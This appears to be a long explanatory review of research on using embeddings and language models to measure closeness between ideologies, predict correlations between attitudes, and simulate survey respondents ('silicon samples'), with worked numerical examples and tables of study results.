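In *How memetics can go mainstream*, the blogger defenderofthebasic describes a tool that uses embeddings to place words on a line between two others. On a line from "good" to "evil", "kittens" and "obama" came out as good, "hitler" as evil, and "trump" in between. With OpenAI's embeddings, "capitalism" and "communism" both fell near the middle, and communism was slightly closer to good. With Anthropic's model, both fell close to evil, and capitalism was closer to good.

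The blogger suggests that the two words end up together because subcultures that love and hate each of them pull in opposite directions. This is a plausible claim about text, but a word with no moral connotations, such as "gravel", might also land in the middle. A researcher could test the two explanations by training one set of embeddings on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text. If the blogger is right, each word should move towards opposite poles in the two sets, while "gravel" should stay in the middle. The existing result doesn't settle which system writers prefer, since the two models disagree about the order. It also can't show that the two doctrines are close, because a single axis leaves out every other difference between them, just as latitude alone puts Madrid and New York in almost the same place.

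In *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, Hoffman calls language models "searchable holograms" of their training text and questions them to learn about habits of writing. When asked about Iranian missile strikes on countries that host American bases, Claude and Grok both concluded that the strikes were aimed at military targets, then failed to build on that conclusion. Claude added an unsupported claim and some filler, and Grok affirmed and denied the conclusion in the same reply. ChatGPT answered that question without trouble, but it kept returning to the official cooking temperature for poultry after accepting data showing that a lower one was safe. The essay attributes these failures to institutional narratives the models absorbed, in which one party breaks the rules and everyone else merely follows them. This explanation comes from a long summary that Claude wrote.

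This supports, at most, a claim about how people write. Post-training is a strong alternative explanation, because developers have their own reasons to make a chatbot cautious about wars and undercooked chicken. Asking models the same questions before post-training would help separate the two explanations. The evidence is also thin. It covers only three chatbots and two topics, and Claude wrote its summary only after Hoffman had led it through the diagnosis. The summary also suggests that people fail to build on uncomfortable conclusions in the same way, but these conversations don't test that.

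### A map built from votes

In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that nearness would reflect which people hold which beliefs, instead of inferring it from ordinary text. They used data from Debate.org, where users argued for or against a proposition and others voted on the debate. The data cover 59,986 propositions and the positions of 40,280 users between 2007 and 2018. They turned each position into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified."

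They then built sets of three beliefs. If many users who agreed that abortion is justified also agreed that same-sex marriage should be legal, the second belief could serve as a positive example for the first. The negative example was either the opposite of the first belief or something that people who held the opposite belief also supported. Training reduced this quantity for about 1.35 million such triplets:

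max( distance to the positive − distance to the negative + 5, 0 )

If the positive example is 12 units away and the negative one 14, the loss is 3, and training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Once the negative is at least 5 units farther away than the positive, the loss is 0 and the triplet has no further effect on training.

Before this training, the model put the positive example nearer in only 38% of triplets from debates held out of the training, which is worse than guessing. The first version of the paper, *Neural embedding of beliefs reveals the role of relative dissonance* (2024), attributes this to wording, because "agree" and "disagree" statements about the same proposition differ by a single word. Training raised the figure to 67%, but it also made the distances depend less on meaning and more on who believed what. The model became worse at judging whether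 two ordinary sentences mean the same thing, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

Lee and colleagues placed each user at the average of their beliefs. Democrats and Republicans formed separate clusters, as did Christians and atheists, although the training used none of these labels. For each of 48 issues, the researchers also measured the distance between supporters and opponents. This distance had a correlation of 0.63 with how much Democrats and Republicans differed on the issue.

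Predicting individuals was harder. For a debate that was new to the model, Lee and colleagues predicted that a user would take whichever side was nearer to the user's position. This was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% for always choosing the more common side. The untrained model had already reached 56.5%, so training on votes added only 2.5 points. Accuracy depended on the relative difference between the two distances:

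d* = (distance to the farther side − distance to the nearer side) / distance to the nearer side

When d* was close to 0, users chose the nearer side about half the time. When d* was about 1.5, meaning one side was two and a half times as far away as the other, they almost always chose the nearer side. A small gap on the map is therefore almost useless for predicting what someone will choose, but a large gap is informative. Users' choices were also easier to predict on religion and philosophy than on sports and games.

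Nearness on this map is evidence that the same people hold both beliefs, which is the second meaning in the table. It doesn't show that the beliefs have anything in common as doctrines. For example, belief in God and opposition to abortion are close on the map, although neither implies the other. The map is also based on mostly American users who chose to spend time on a debate site, and it combines eleven years of data without accounting for change over time. For a belief that no one on the site voted on, the model has to infer a position from the wording, which brings back some of the original problem.

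Similar wording and shared users are also hard to separate completely. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* used data from the same site to test how well GPT-4o could infer users' parties from what they wrote on various topics. GPT-4o did better on topics whose text resembled political debate (a correlation of 0.57) and on topics that shared more users with politics (0.63). The paper notes that the two go together because politically active users bring their language to other topics.

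### Two ways of asking

Even with the model and the words fixed, the answer depends on how a researcher measures the association. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks from psychology on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In free association, a model responded to each noun with five words, and repeated this 126 times. In forced choice, it saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared once with every other noun.

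Both tasks give every noun a list of counts. The researchers corrected these lists for common responses and measured the cosine similarity between them. They then compared these similarities with those in the same model's hidden states, across 500,000 pairs of nouns.

| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
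| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of static embeddings | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of possible responses. Two related words can easily produce free associations that barely overlap, which makes the words look unrelated. Forced choice limits the responses to a fixed set of words and makes the model compare them. Its advantage over free association was greatest for abstract nouns, such as those for feelings and attributes, but it matched the hidden states less well for rarer words. Both findings matter here because names of ideologies are abstract and many are rare, though the study included no movements.

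Forced choice is a rough guide. Only 20% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its five nearest by forced choice. A researcher using hidden states and another using forced choice could therefore find different movements nearest to the League in the same model, without either making a mistake. Forced choice also returns two names even if none of the sixteen is close to the League. Agreement with the hidden states only shows that a task captures what is inside the model, so a task that matched them perfectly could still reproduce accusations from the training text.

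### Reciting a theory and applying it

If a model could apply doctrines to new cases, that would be a better way to compare them than distance. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested seven models, most of them among the leading open models of December 2024, on two philosophers with opposed theories of justice. John Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if, among other conditions, they benefit the worst off. Robert Nozick held that any distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their property without violating anyone's rights.

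The models had to say how each philosopher would ensure justice in a world of sentient geometric shapes. In this world, shapes with fewer angles can join the ruling council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. Asghari and Biały found nothing similar online, so a model could not just recite an answer. They graded the answers as they would grade student essays.

All seven models recalled Rawls's theory, and five applied it properly. Only four fully recalled Nozick's, and four applied it. Only the reasoning model QwQ-32B recalled and applied both theories and also re-examined its own answers. It first proposed compensating shapes with many angles, then noted that Rawls would allow the other shapes an advantage if it helped the worst off.

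The models' mistakes are the most relevant result for judging closeness. Qwen 2.5 7B attributed the principle about the worst off to Nozick, although it is the core of Rawls's theory, which Nozick opposed. Llama 3.1 8B made nearly the same mistake. Textbooks often discuss the two philosophers together, so the models may have mixed up their views for that reason, though the test can't confirm it. Asghari and Biały graded the answers themselves and used a single scenario. The models are also two years old, and current ones would probably do better.

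A researcher could extend the test to movements by writing 50 new policy cases, having a model answer each as the League and as the Union, and counting the matches. Officials from each movement would need to answer some of the cases too, because a model that had learned about the Union from its critics would apply the critics' version of its doctrine.

### Checking a claim of closeness

Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI analysis" confirms the Land League is a front for the Hearth Union, because a model rates their closeness 8 out of 10. The first step in checking this is to identify which relation the report claims. A front is controlled by another group, so the relevant evidence is about the League's officers and money. The fact that both movements left the same party in 1998 has little bearing on whether the Union controls the League.

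A rival explanation for the rating is that opponents have repeated the accusation so often that the model associates the two names. An 8 is useful evidence only if it is more likely under actual control than under this explanation. A researcher can estimate both likelihoods by having the model rate pairs of groups whose relations are on record. Suppose it gives at least 8 to 18 of 20 pairs in which one group controls the other, and to 15 of 20 pairs of independent groups that writers often name together. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which would raise a 20% probability of control to about 23%.

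The last step is to find a measure on which the two explanations predict different results. Repeating an accusation doesn't change who runs a group or handles its money, so the League's register of officers and accounts would distinguish the two explanations. Membership lists are less decisive because politically active people join many groups. The 45 shared members are 15 times the number expected by chance, but if the League also shares 50 members with a birdwatching society the size of the Union, that overlap is ordinary.

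When no such records exist, a researcher can still test the rival explanation by training embeddings only on articles from before the accusation first appeared, or only on what the two movements publish themselves. If the closeness disappears in both tests, the accusation probably created it. If it remains, control is still only one possibility, because the League and the Union both write about the dam, and that could also make them close.

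## Which attitudes go together

Two opinions go together when the same people tend to hold both. Researchers can measure this by surveying people about both and calculating the correlation between their answers. A negative correlation means that people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. A language model's estimate of the correlation is a claim about people's opinions, and it can be tested independently against the survey. But a model can get the estimate right just by recognising that the two questions mean similar things.

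### What wording alone predicts

In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) introduce their semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers correlate largely because the questions overlap in meaning. In their example, anyone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday". An employee who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job". A researcher who then reports that contented employees tend to stay may have found little more than that the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

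To test the theory, Arnulf and colleagues used two programs to score how similar the questions in several surveys were. One program used vectors learned from press articles, the other used a database of word meanings, and neither used any survey answers. The researchers then checked how much of the variation in the correlations between answers these scores could account for. All the respondents were in Norway.

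| Respondents | Subject of the survey | Variation that wording accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Their manager's leadership | 79% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation and work | 53% |
| 981 employees of the armed forces | Leadership, motivation and work | 47% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% |

Personality tests deliberately ask about varied behaviour, which probably explains the last row. The 79% also depends partly on the researchers' decisions. Like the embedding models that Blair and colleagues tested, these programs rate opposite statements as similar, so they can't tell when two answers should go in opposite directions. In the first survey, 264 of the 990 correlations were negative. Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide which similarity scores to make negative, and identified 255 of the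 264. As with the two parties in the Senate, separating two groups correctly can by itself produce much of the agreement. *Measuring the menu, not the food*, a later paper on the same theory, says that wording can predict around 80 to 90% of response patterns, which is closer to the best of these results than to the typical one.

In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) started with a standard embedding model, which had the same trouble with opposites. They trained it first on sentences that contradict each other, so that opposites would get negative scores, and then on about 74,000 correlations from earlier surveys. They then predicted the correlations among 246 new questions and compared them with the correlations in the answers of 387 Americans.

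The predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between single questions, and at 0.84 with those between whole scales (sets of questions that measure the same trait). Before the extra training, the figures were 0.33 and 0.50. Scales are easier to predict because averaging several questions cancels out some of the quirks in their wording. Even so, Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive prediction for two scales is only about as precise as a survey of 20 people.

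In Hommel and Arslan's study, accuracy was lowest for questions about attitudes, at 0.34, compared with 0.75 for questions about work. Attitude questions correlate less with each other, so there is less to predict. Hommel and Arslan also tried to avoid scales about specific social issues, so their study is a weak test for opinions on guns or abortion.

Wording is a special problem for surveys because the meaning of a question affects how people answer it, whereas the way writers describe two cities doesn't affect the distance between them. A model that captures only the meaning of sentences can therefore legitimately estimate some of the correlations between answers, but its success is then evidence about the questions and not about the people.

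Predicting other correlations requires knowledge of people. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) describes a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one group in people's answers but not in the wording. The two plausibly have the same bodily causes, even though people describe them differently. Better sentence models haven't solved the problem of opposites. In Yanitski and Westbury's analysis of a personality questionnaire, opposite statements about the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for statements about different traits.

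### Guns and the climate

Americans' views on gun ownership and climate policy are linked, even though the two topics seem unrelated. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned links like this. They had 376 US adults rate their agreement with 64 statements, adapted from Pew Research Center polls, on a five-point scale. This gave 2,016 pairs of statements to compare. Agreement with "The government should prioritize addressing climate change" correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

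For each pair of statements, GPT-4o received a person's answer to one and predicted their answer to the other. Covering all five possible answers in both directions took 64 × 63 × 5 = 20,160 prompts, or ten per pair. GPT-4o's estimate for each pair was the correlation between the answers in the prompts and the answers it predicted.

Across all the pairs, GPT-4o's estimates correlated at 0.80 with those from the survey. For pairs with little similarity in wording (a cosine below 0.20), the correlation was still 0.77. Shared meaning therefore can't explain most of the result, and GPT-4o must have learned something about which opinions Americans tend to combine.

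People find it hard to guess which attitudes or traits go together. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus guessed these correlations better than most laypeople and most academic experts. But the median of the experts' guesses was more accurate than either model on most measures.

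### Direction, order and strength

The survey correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most of them near the middle. GPT-4o's estimates clustered near −1 and 1.

A model can predict average answers correctly and still overstate the correlation between two attitudes. Suppose that for climate answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model predicts gun answers of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The correlation is 0.95. Now suppose that real people's average gun answers match these predictions exactly, but individuals vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the five climate answers are equally common, the correlation among people is 0.57. The model overstates the correlation because it predicts the same gun answer for everyone who gave the same climate answer, while real people's answers vary.

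Ma and Powell found little variation in GPT-4o's answers, partly because they used a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer every time. But they also tried sampling repeated answers and asking for probabilities, and neither produced much more variation.

The next table shows what the exaggeration means in practice. All the correlations except the 0.58 are invented. The last two columns give the percentage of people who would be in the same half of the sample on both statements, whether the more or the less favourable half, if answers followed a bell curve.

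| Pair | Correlation in people | Model's estimate | Same side of both | Same side, if the model were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and guns | 0.58 | 0.97 | 70% | 92% |
| Pair 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 60% | 86% |
| Pair 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 53% | 67% |
| Pair 4 | −0.35 | −0.95 | 39% | 10% |

The model puts the four pairs in the right order, which would help a pollster who can ask about only a few of them. But if a campaign relied on the model's estimates to send gun-control leaflets to everyone who cares about the climate, it would be wrong about 30% of those people instead of the 8% it expected.

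Even the order is less certain than the 0.80 suggests. The survey correlations roughly followed a bell curve centred near zero, so a model that returned only 1 or −1, and always got the sign right, would also reach a correlation of about 0.80 with them (√(2/π) for a perfect bell curve centred at zero). It would give the same answer for a correlation of 0.1 as for one of 0.7. GPT-4o presumably gets some signs wrong, so its estimates must also contain some information about strength. But most of the 0.80 could come from predicting which opinions go together and which are opposed.

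### The pull of similar wording

Ma and Powell found some signs that similar wording biased GPT-4o. They ranked pairs of statements by how strongly the statements were linked, once using the survey and once using GPT-4o's estimates. When people linked two statements less strongly than the wording would suggest, GPT-4o ranked the pair too high 64% of the time. When people linked them more strongly, it ranked the pair too low 72% of the time. However, any imperfect estimator would show some of this pattern, because the researchers sorted the pairs by whether the survey figure was unusually low or high.

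Their last experiment is better evidence. GPT-4o used each participant's answers to three statements to predict their answer to a fourth. It was exactly right 43.5% of the time when the three statements were the most similar in wording to the fourth, and 40.4% when they were dissimilar but strongly correlated with it in the survey. Chance was 29.4%. A statistical model trained on the survey reached 47.7% and 44.4%, so GPT-4o was not far below the accuracy possible from those answers.

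For 24 of the 64 statements, the dissimilar statements were the better guide. In those cases, the trained model gained 3.4 percentage points by using the dissimilar statements, while GPT-4o gained only 0.8. GPT-4o can use links between dissimilar statements, but it seems to miss some of the information they provide.

All of these results come from an unrepresentative sample. The participants were paid volunteers with an average age of 37, including 198 Democrats and 85 Republicans. The correlations in a representative sample could be weaker or stronger, and GPT-4o might match them better or worse.

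### Exaggeration in other studies

Other researchers have found the same exaggeration with different models. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-question personality test and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations between questionnaires in Gemini 2.5's predictions closely followed the pattern of the human ones (R² = 0.92) but were about 1.42 times as large, so a human correlation of 0.50 would become about 0.71. All the models they tested exaggerated the correlations.

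One likely reason is that the models derived all their predictions for a person from the same 20 answers. In real life, a bad week or a difficult boss can affect someone's answers to one questionnaire but not another, which weakens the correlation between the two.

Dividing by 1.42 corrects an exaggeration this regular, but researchers need human answers to find the right number, which differs between models. Dividing also doesn't always work. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a simulated sample in which attitudes and performance correlated at 0.748, compared with 0.372 in people. In that sample, attitudes predicted performance better than engagement did, the reverse of the order in people. Dividing both predictors' correlations by the same constant would not correct that order.

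The error can also be concentrated in one group. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examined a question about the workplace to which respondents could answer "similar". Among men who said that traditional values didn't describe them well, 78.0% gave that answer, and the model predicted 80.7%. Among men who said that traditional values did describe them, 56.3% gave it, but the model predicted 16.0%. The model was right that traditional men were less likely to give the answer, but it wrongly predicted that most of them wouldn't.

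### People or commentary about people

A model could learn that concern about the climate goes with support for gun control either from forum users who write about both subjects or from commentary, such as a column about what liberals want. Both sources would teach it that the two attitudes are positively correlated. Commentary would probably make the correlation look too strong, because columnists describe typical liberals and conservatives and have little reason to mention the many people with mixed views.

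People's writing about themselves could also exaggerate the link. The politically active do most of the writing about politics, and the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that their opinions are much more connected than those of most voters.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) offers some evidence for the influence of commentary. It uses two American surveys and one South Korean survey that asked people whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. In a study the paper cites, people were willing to share 16% of the headlines they judged inaccurate. In the three surveys, belief and willingness to share correlated at 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34. Language models that answered for the same people, using detailed profiles, consistently overstated the link between belief and sharing.

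The models also relied too heavily on people's attitudes and habits, such as their trust in science, and largely ignored whom people talked to, which mattered in the human data. Choi and colleagues searched openly available training text for related passages and concluded that the distortions probably reflect how writers present misinformation. That would make sense if journalists and researchers attribute belief in false claims to education or politics more often than to friends. But the search was exploratory and can't show that those passages caused the errors.

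Ma and Powell's results fit either source. A survey could help separate the two by asking people for their own opinions and for their guesses about how a typical liberal or conservative would answer. If a model's estimates matched the correlations implied by the guesses better than they matched the correlations among people's own opinions, the model would have learned a shared stereotype. Garg and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared word embeddings with both the census and people's ratings of occupations.

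### Politics in talk about other subjects

If opinions on different subjects go together, someone's remarks about religion or cars should help predict their politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o infer people's parties from what they wrote on Debate.org and Reddit. They scored its answers using F1, a measure of accuracy where random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

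GPT-4o scored 0.74 from Debate.org users' arguments about religion, almost as high as from their arguments about politics (0.75). It scored about 0.69 from arguments about science and health, and less from those about sports, music and fashion. On subjects other than politics, it scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit using only the posts it was most confident about. Lee and colleagues gave it no labelled examples, and the conventional programs they trained on such examples mostly did worse.

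Some of the most revealing words were names that have acquired political associations, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". But members of both parties used many of the other revealing words, such as "minimum wage", about equally often, so GPT-4o must also have used what people wrote about those topics.

In this study, GPT-4o's confidence ratings also reflected, to some extent, how strong the evidence was. Its F1 score was around 0.5 where its confidence was lowest and above 0.8 where it was highest. It did worse at judging strength on Ma and Powell's pairs, where nearly every link came out strong. The difference may be because a whole post contains much more information than one answer on a five-point scale.

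The people in the study were easier to classify than most, because Debate.org users had chosen to state their party, and Lee and colleagues picked Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with mixed views, for whom GPT-4o's estimates of correlations would be most misleading.

Predicting particular opinions is harder than guessing a party. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa et al., 2025) tested how well nine small open models predict a user's later positions, using data from the same debate site as the belief map in the previous section. It excluded earlier statements worded much like the ones to be predicted. The average F1 score was 0.505 with no information about the user, 0.560 with personal details, 0.565 with earlier positions, and 0.578 with both personal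 details and earlier positions.

Earlier positions helped most on subjects such as cars and travel. On politics and religion, they added little to the personal details. But those details included the user's own description of their political ideology and religion, so the models already had a good summary of those positions.

### Other countries and unpublished surveys

A method that uses only the wording of questions makes the same prediction for every country, apart from differences introduced by translation. Arnulf and colleagues calculated similarity from English text and used it to predict the answers of Norwegians. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* asks whether surveys with results this predictable can detect cultural differences. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used wording to predict how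 19 values, such as hedonism and security, relate to one another. Their predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in the human data, and the resulting map of values resembled one made from answers in 49 countries. But those answers were pooled, which hides the differences between countries that a model would need to predict.

The studies of Chinese and South Korean respondents suggest that exaggeration isn't limited to Americans, but they don't test whether a model reproduces how the links between attitudes differ between countries. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing small models with the World Values Survey on 193 questions for ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East. In one method, the prompt specified which group the model should answer for. In the other, the model had received extra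 training on what members of each group wrote on Reddit.

The extra training brought the answers to individual questions closer to the survey, but neither method reproduced which answers went together. Williams and colleagues calculated the correlations from the averages of the ten groups, so their result is about differences between groups, not between individuals.

Models may also have been trained on the survey data. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared a survey about automated vehicles with one about light electric vehicles. Only the first survey's data are online. Three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, predicted some of each person's answers from the others. Two simple programs did the same task by choosing whichever answer was worded most like one the person had already given.

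The language models always beat the simple programs on the public survey, but they lost their advantage on the unpublished one when given only a fifth of the answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also scored how well the completed data preserved the correlations between questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fifth of the answers known, the language models scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the public survey, while the simple programs scored 0.71 and 0.74. On the unpublished survey, the language models scored 0.87 to 0.91, while the simple programs scored 0.91 and 0.95.

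The models may have memorized parts of the public survey. They may also have learned more about automated vehicles, which researchers have studied far more than light electric ones. Comparing two surveys on different subjects can't separate these explanations.

A stronger test would use an issue that arose after a model's training text ended. In the week a new controversy begins, a pollster could ask the same people about it and about several older issues, such as guns and the climate. The model would get a description of the controversy and predict which of the older opinions go with each side. It would have to infer the answer from what its training text contained about the people who hold those opinions.

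## Simulated survey respondents

If a model has learned which opinions tend to go together, it might be able to answer a whole survey as a particular kind of person. A researcher describes someone, such as a married 45-year-old Catholic nurse in Ohio, has the model answer every question as that person, and repeats this with thousands of other descriptions. Each person simulated this way is a simulated respondent, and researchers call a group of them a silicon sample. The method is attractive because surveys are getting more expensive and fewer people agree to take part. Companies already sell silicon samples.

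Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories, built from details of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters. They argued that a model has "algorithmic fidelity" to a group if, given the right backstory, its answers reproduce that group's patterns of attitudes. When GPT-3 completed the backstories with a vote for president, its choices correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes the respondents reported.

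The backstories included party and ideology, which were nearly enough to predict how most people voted, as party labels were for senators. GPT-3 did much worse for independents, whose votes can't be predicted from a party label. Argyle and colleagues made their claim about groups rather than individuals, and most later research has tested how far it extends to the people in those groups.

### People without a simulated counterpart

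Researchers usually check a simulated sample one question at a time, for example by comparing the percentage who agree with each statement to the percentage in a real survey. A sample can pass that check even if its respondents combine answers in ways that real people don't.

In an invented example, four people rate two proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Anna and Ben oppose both, while Carla and David support both. A model produces four simulated respondents whose answers are 1 and 5, 1 and 4, 5 and 1, and 5 and 2. Each proposal gets the same set of ratings as it did from the four people, but every simulated respondent supports one proposal and opposes the other.

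The distance between two respondents is the difference between their answers to each question, divided by the largest possible difference (here 4) and averaged over all questions. Anna and Ben differ by 0 on the first question and by 1 on the second, so their distance is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125.

| Person | Reduce income differences | Build public housing | Distance to nearest other person | Distance to nearest simulated respondent |
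|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The largest distance to a simulated respondent is three times the largest distance to another person. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) call this ratio the respondent coverage gap. They use the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance, so that a few unusual people don't determine the gap. A gap of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as a second sample of real people would be. When they replaced the simulated respondents with other real ones, the average gap was 1.00.

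One study used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). It defined 1,333 groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight attributes, and each group had at least 100 real members. Six models each simulated 100 members of every group. Each simulated person answered the questions in random order, with up to three of their earlier answers included in the prompt. This required more than 13 million prompts per model.

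Three statistical methods that use no language model also generated respondents for comparison. The first draws each answer independently from the group's real percentages, so it ignores correlations between answers. The second also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions. The third divides each group into two types of people with different answer percentages.

The table also gives a reverse ratio, which starts from each simulated respondent and measures the distance to the nearest real person.

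| Source of respondents | World Values Survey: coverage gap | Reverse ratio | ANES: coverage gap | Reverse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
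| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

All six models did worse than independent draws. This comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same groups of people they were scored against. For the larger groups, Kumagae and Kaneko also fitted the methods to 100 members and scored them against 100 others. The language models still had larger gaps, except that Llama tied with independent draws on the ANES. The statistical methods need real answers from the group, so they can help measure how much a simulated sample gets wrong, but a researcher without survey data can't use them instead.

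The models' errors came partly from wrong percentages. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers to match the group's real percentages on every question, the gap on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly smaller than the gap for independent draws. The models therefore capture some information about which answers belong to the same person, but less than a table of pairwise correlations does.

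The reverse ratio shows that the models failed in different ways. Llama's simulated respondents were unusually close to real people (0.72 on the World Values Survey), but they bunched around typical sets of answers, so many real people had no counterpart. Similarly, if all four simulated respondents in the example had answered exactly as Anna did, the reverse ratio would be 0, but none of them would be close to Carla or David. Qwen's ratio of 1.21 on the ANES means that some of its respondents combined answers in ways that hardly anyone does.

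Kumagae and Kaneko tried several remedies on a subset of the groups. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. On the ANES, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat independent draws, but by no more than 0.016, and no setting did as well as pairwise correlations. With 10,000 generated respondents per group, the three open models tested still scored 1.09 to 1.13, and they would need very roughly half a million per group to reach 1. The study covered only the United States and used plain prompts without long backstories.

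### Country averages and the people behind them

A model that fails to match individuals could still be useful for comparing countries. Wang (2026) tested this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as 685 real respondents from each country, using backstories of up to 20 details. The figures below are for Qwen, which did better.

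For each question, Wang measured the correlation between the real and simulated country averages. With only gender, age and birth year in the backstory, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Further details didn't consistently help, and some made the averages worse, including household income on questions about income. With the full backstory, the median was 0.44.

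Giving each person the wrong country lowered the correlation with the real averages below what the model achieved with no country name, so the model was using the name. It is less clear what the model associated with the name. It might have learned published survey results, what people write about the country, or stereotypes. Wang cites research on 49 cultures in which people agreed about national characters, but their descriptions didn't match the personalities measured in those countries. A model could learn the same mistakes.

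Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. The worst case, with a correlation of −0.82, was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The prompt gave only the scale "1-5", and the model apparently treated low numbers as disagreement when on this question they mean agreement. When Wang described the ends of such scales in words, including the country name improved the rankings instead of worsening them on eight of the ten questions tested. Because of how the prompt was formatted, the first result was a badly misleading guide to what the model associates with European countries.

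Wang also predicted each country's average from the other countries in its region, without using a language model. These predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the real averages, compared with 0.52 when the model was given only the country name. That difference is within the variation between two runs of the same model. But the regional predictions had a much smaller median error, 5.6% of the length of the scale compared with 18.0% for the full backstories, and were closer on 41 of the 42 questions.

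Regional averages did better because they came from people who had answered the same questions on the same scale. Neighbouring countries often resemble each other, so their average is usually near the right level. The model ranked the countries roughly correctly, but its answers were too high on average in all 30, by between 0.36 and 1.40 points, and its country averages were only about a quarter as spread out as the real ones. Wang cites a similar result for life satisfaction in 64 countries, where ordinary regressions beat four language models. Regional averages require a survey in the neighbouring countries. If there isn't one, the model's ranking might be useful for topics on which researchers have tested it elsewhere, such as trust in the police (about 0.80).

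Within countries, the simulated answers barely predicted individuals' real answers. The median correlation between a person's answer and their simulated counterpart's was at most 0.028, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. About 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random variation between runs. How well a model matched a country's average answers didn't predict how well it matched individuals. Across the 42 questions, Qwen's average answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the real averages in Switzerland and 0.75 in Israel, but its correlation with individuals' answers was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel.

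### The typical member of a group

Wang's models were small and two years old. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on the same European survey, using 14,000 respondents from 28 countries and 15 attitude questions. The descriptions included people's personal values. The simulated answers correlated with those of the person described at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. These correlations are higher than Wang's, probably in part because they reflect differences between people across countries as well as within them.

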